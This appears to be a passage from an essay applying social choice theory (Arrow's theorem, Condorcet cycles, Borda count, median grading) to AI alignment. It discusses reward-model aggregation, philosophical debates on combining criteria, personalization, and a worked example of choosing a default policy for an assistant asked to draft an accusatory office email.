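Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options. A policy's impact is the average change it makes to each feature, so a person's gain is a weighted sum of those changes. Their main theorem is that the possible impacts form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides in which any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Each impact inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the model, apart from differences that never affect its decisions. A designer can therefore start with the effects they want, such as the highest total welfare that leaves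 no group worse off by more than a set amount, and find a model that produces them.

The theorem does not determine how much weight each person should get, and adding up reported utilities still gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ana triples hers, the assistant always chooses option 1, and her gain rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person removes this incentive, but in the example it also removes the gains from compromise. Holding a separate majority vote on each decision removes those gains too, since it counts only which option each person prefers. With Condorcet's three voters, majority voting also produces the usual cycle. If the three pairs come up equally often, people get each response a third of the time, as they would if a coin flip decided each pair.

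The features can also hide a disagreement. A reward model calculates rewards from features, so it gives the same reward to responses with the same features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts raters' choices than a perfect predictor would, into exactly two parts. The embedding loss is the information lost when the features merge different responses. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of rewards can reproduce.

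Take the earlier cycle of three equal camps. If the features do not distinguish A from C, the merged response beats B half the time and the cycle disappears from view. The excess loss is then all embedding loss. With features that distinguish all three responses, it is all agreement cost. Dong and colleagues prove that, for rewards that predict no more lopsided a split than the features justify,

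excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P

Here e is the average squared error that merging responses introduces into win rates. P is the chance that three random responses form a cycle in which each majority exceeds one half by at least δ, with less weight on cycles that include a lopsided majority. The term ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 - 2δ)). More detailed features reduce e but can raise P.

In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. The theorem does not fully explain this. In the cycle example, more detailed features reduce the formula's lower limit on the loss from 0.037 to 0.012, but the lowest achievable loss stays at 0.038. A flexible enough reward model could always ignore extra features, so detail alone cannot make the best fit worse. The higher loss with more detailed features probably comes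 from restrictions on the rewards or from imperfect training. Leaving out features does not resolve a disagreement, because the raters still want different things.

### Can criteria be voters?

A designer who consults nobody can still have conflicting aims, such as making an assistant helpful, honest and safe. Philosophers of science have debated whether Arrow's theorem applies to such conflicts. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that they can reasonably weigh these criteria in many ways. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable here too, scientists have no acceptable method of combining the criteria, whereas Kuhn thought they had many.

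One objection is that a rule for combining criteria does not need an unrestricted domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion's ranking of given options is fixed, whereas a person can change their mind. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, applies a similar argument to science. New data can change how theories rank on accuracy but not on simplicity. With seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain requires the rule to cover more than 2.2 billion profiles, but at most 511 can arise in Morreau's simple model of science.

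Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that some criteria are fixed, but replies that an impossibility can still hold on a much smaller domain. Okasha reports a partial answer by John Weymark for two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary. If neither criterion allows ties, Arrow's other conditions are compatible, but any three theories include at least one pair that one criterion decides alone.

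Morreau also proves a theorem that matters more for AI. A domain is rich if every possible pattern of rankings of three options occurs somewhere in it, though perhaps for different options each time. A rule is neutral if it treats two pairs of options alike whenever the criteria rank them alike. On a rich domain, no neutral rule that returns an ordering satisfies both unanimity and non-dictatorship.

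There may be only one correct way to rank three candidate replies to a single prompt by safety. But a general-purpose assistant answers millions of prompts, which probably produce nearly every pattern of rankings, and its designer would like one rule for all of them. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, defends unrestricted domain on similar practical grounds, since it would be odd to need a new rule whenever the theories or criteria changed. Fixed criteria therefore help a designer who makes a single choice much more than one who writes a general policy. The designer of a general policy could give up neutrality, for example by giving safety more weight in medical questions than in questions about films, but would then have to sort prompts into categories.

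Okasha prefers to escape the impossibility by using more information than rankings. Bayesian statisticians multiply a theory's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability the theory gives to the evidence. A theory with a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.5 scores 0.10 and beats one with a prior of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.2, which scores 0.08. If the second theory's likelihood were 0.3, it would score 0.12 and win, although the order of the two theories on each criterion would be the same.

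A designer can combine criteria with different units by comparing percentage changes, if each criterion has a natural zero and no negative values. For example, if a new version of an assistant solves 20% more problems per hour but has 10% less uptime, multiplying the two factors gives it 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the old version's score. But the designer could also square one of the factors, which would give that criterion more weight. As Okasha notes, adding information replaces Arrow's problem, that no rule satisfies the conditions, with Kuhn's, that many rules do.

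Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that this escape is often available, because scientific virtues are rarely comparable. Okasha agrees that it works only in some cases. It also works for only some AI objectives. Cost and speed have natural zeros, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one answer to be 10% more honest than another.

Boyer-Kassem suggests asking only for grades, such as Good or Poor, on a scale that all the criteria share. Ranking options by their median grade then satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an impossibility returns if graders may have very different thresholds for the same grade. A designer must therefore be able to say that Good for honesty is as good as Good for speed, which is already a comparison between criteria.

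### Separate models for separate users

Developers could train different models for different people instead of finding a common objective. Mishra concludes from Arrow's and Sen's theorems that no democratic vote can align one model with everyone. He proposes narrow alignment, in which separate models each serve a particular group or task, and recommends that developers publish the voting rules they use.

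The conclusion is too strong. Arrow's theorem does not rule out voting rules that treat all raters equally, such as the Borda count, and the liberty condition in Sen's theorem protects only private choices. No single model will please everyone in every respect, but that is true without either theorem. Narrow alignment is still attractive where a reply affects only the person who reads it. If half of users want short answers and half want long ones, a length setting can satisfy both groups without a vote.

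Many replies affect other people too. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They may like to travel fast, while the resulting pollution harms everyone else. In one study, energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how such a car was programmed. Personalization is still a form of aggregation here, because it amounts to giving everyone outside the car a weight of zero.

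Members of a group also disagree, so a model for each group still needs an aggregation rule. A model for each person still has to balance that person's wishes against their welfare. A developer can personalize within common limits, for example by letting passengers choose the route but not the top speed. People then need to agree on fewer questions, though probably the most contested ones.

### One default reply policy

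Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an email to the whole office accusing a colleague of incompetence. The assistant has heard only one side of the story. Its developers want a single default policy for such requests and are considering three:

- Comply: write the angry email as requested.
- Improve: write a calmer and more persuasive accusation.
- Delay: suggest talking to the colleague first, and write nothing yet.

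They grade each policy as Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor or Bad:

| Policy | User's stated wish | User's later benefit | Avoiding harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Excellent | Bad | Fair |
| Improve | Good | Excellent | Poor |
| Delay | Poor | Fair | Excellent |

Improve does the colleague the most harm because people are more likely to believe a calm accusation. If each criterion counts as one vote, majority rule produces a Condorcet cycle in which Comply beats Improve, Improve beats Delay, and Delay beats Comply, each on two criteria. The developers can still choose any of these policies without contradiction. Arrow's theorem limits them only if they want a general rule that works from rankings alone.

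The developers could drop independence of irrelevant alternatives and use the Borda count, which gives a three-way tie. But if someone adds a slightly worse version of Improve, ranked just below the original on every criterion, Improve wins with 6 points, against 5 for Comply and 4 for Delay. The developers would have to accept that the default can depend on which variants someone thought to list.

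The developers could instead drop non-dictatorship by putting harm to others first and using the other criteria only to break ties. This rule selects Delay, but it would let the smallest difference in estimated harm outweigh any benefit to the user. Okasha considers a similar rule for science, which puts fit with the data first, and objects that data contain errors. Estimates of harm also contain errors. Treating small differences as ties would help, but the developers would have to decide what counts as small.

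Justifying a domain restriction requires facts about the cases. If calm emails do less harm than angry ones, the ranking by harm would be Delay, Improve, Comply. All three rankings would then be single-peaked, and Improve would beat both other policies. To find out, the developers would need to know what happens to people accused in such emails, and the answer would apply only to this type of request.

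The developers might instead accept occasional cycles. A sample of real requests would show how often the criteria conflict in this way, but the developers would also need to measure how much the choice of reply matters in those cases. A cycle that appears once in 10,000 requests matters little if the replies differ only in tone, but it matters a great deal if one of them would lead to somebody losing a job.

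Using the grades as well as the rankings gives a definite answer. Improve wins because its median grade is Good, while the others have a median of Fair. But Improve would still win if its grade for avoiding harm fell from Poor to Bad, since its median would not change, so this rule gives the colleague little protection.

Adding up points gives harm more influence but requires an exchange rate between the criteria. With 4 points for Excellent down to 0 for Bad, Improve gets 8, Delay 7 and Comply 6. If avoiding harm counts double, Delay wins with 11 points, against 9 for Improve and 8 for Comply. The developers could also exclude any policy graded Poor or worse for harm and then choose the highest total, which selects Delay whether or not harm counts double. This limit seems easier to defend than an exact exchange rate, although the developers must still decide where to set it and accept that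 no benefit to the user can justify crossing it.

If the developers drew lots and weighted the criteria equally, the maximal lottery would give each policy a one-third chance. A third of the accused colleagues would then face the most damaging email, so the developers would have to find even that email acceptable.

They could also leave the policies unranked. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a common way around Arrow's theorem, which is to keep only the Pareto front, the options that no other option improves on without being worse in some respect. All three policies are on it, so that doesn't help here. The assistant could ask the user, who knows what they want and may have a good idea of what will benefit them, but the user cannot speak for the colleague. While the assistant waits for an answer, it writes nothing, which has much the same effect as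 Delay.

The developers may also disagree about how much harm should count. If that weight is their only disagreement and their preferences are single-peaked, they can adopt the median of their preferred weights. If they also disagree about the weight of the user's later benefit, majority voting can again produce cycles. People in the colleague's position have a vote on these weights only if the developers decided beforehand to give them one.
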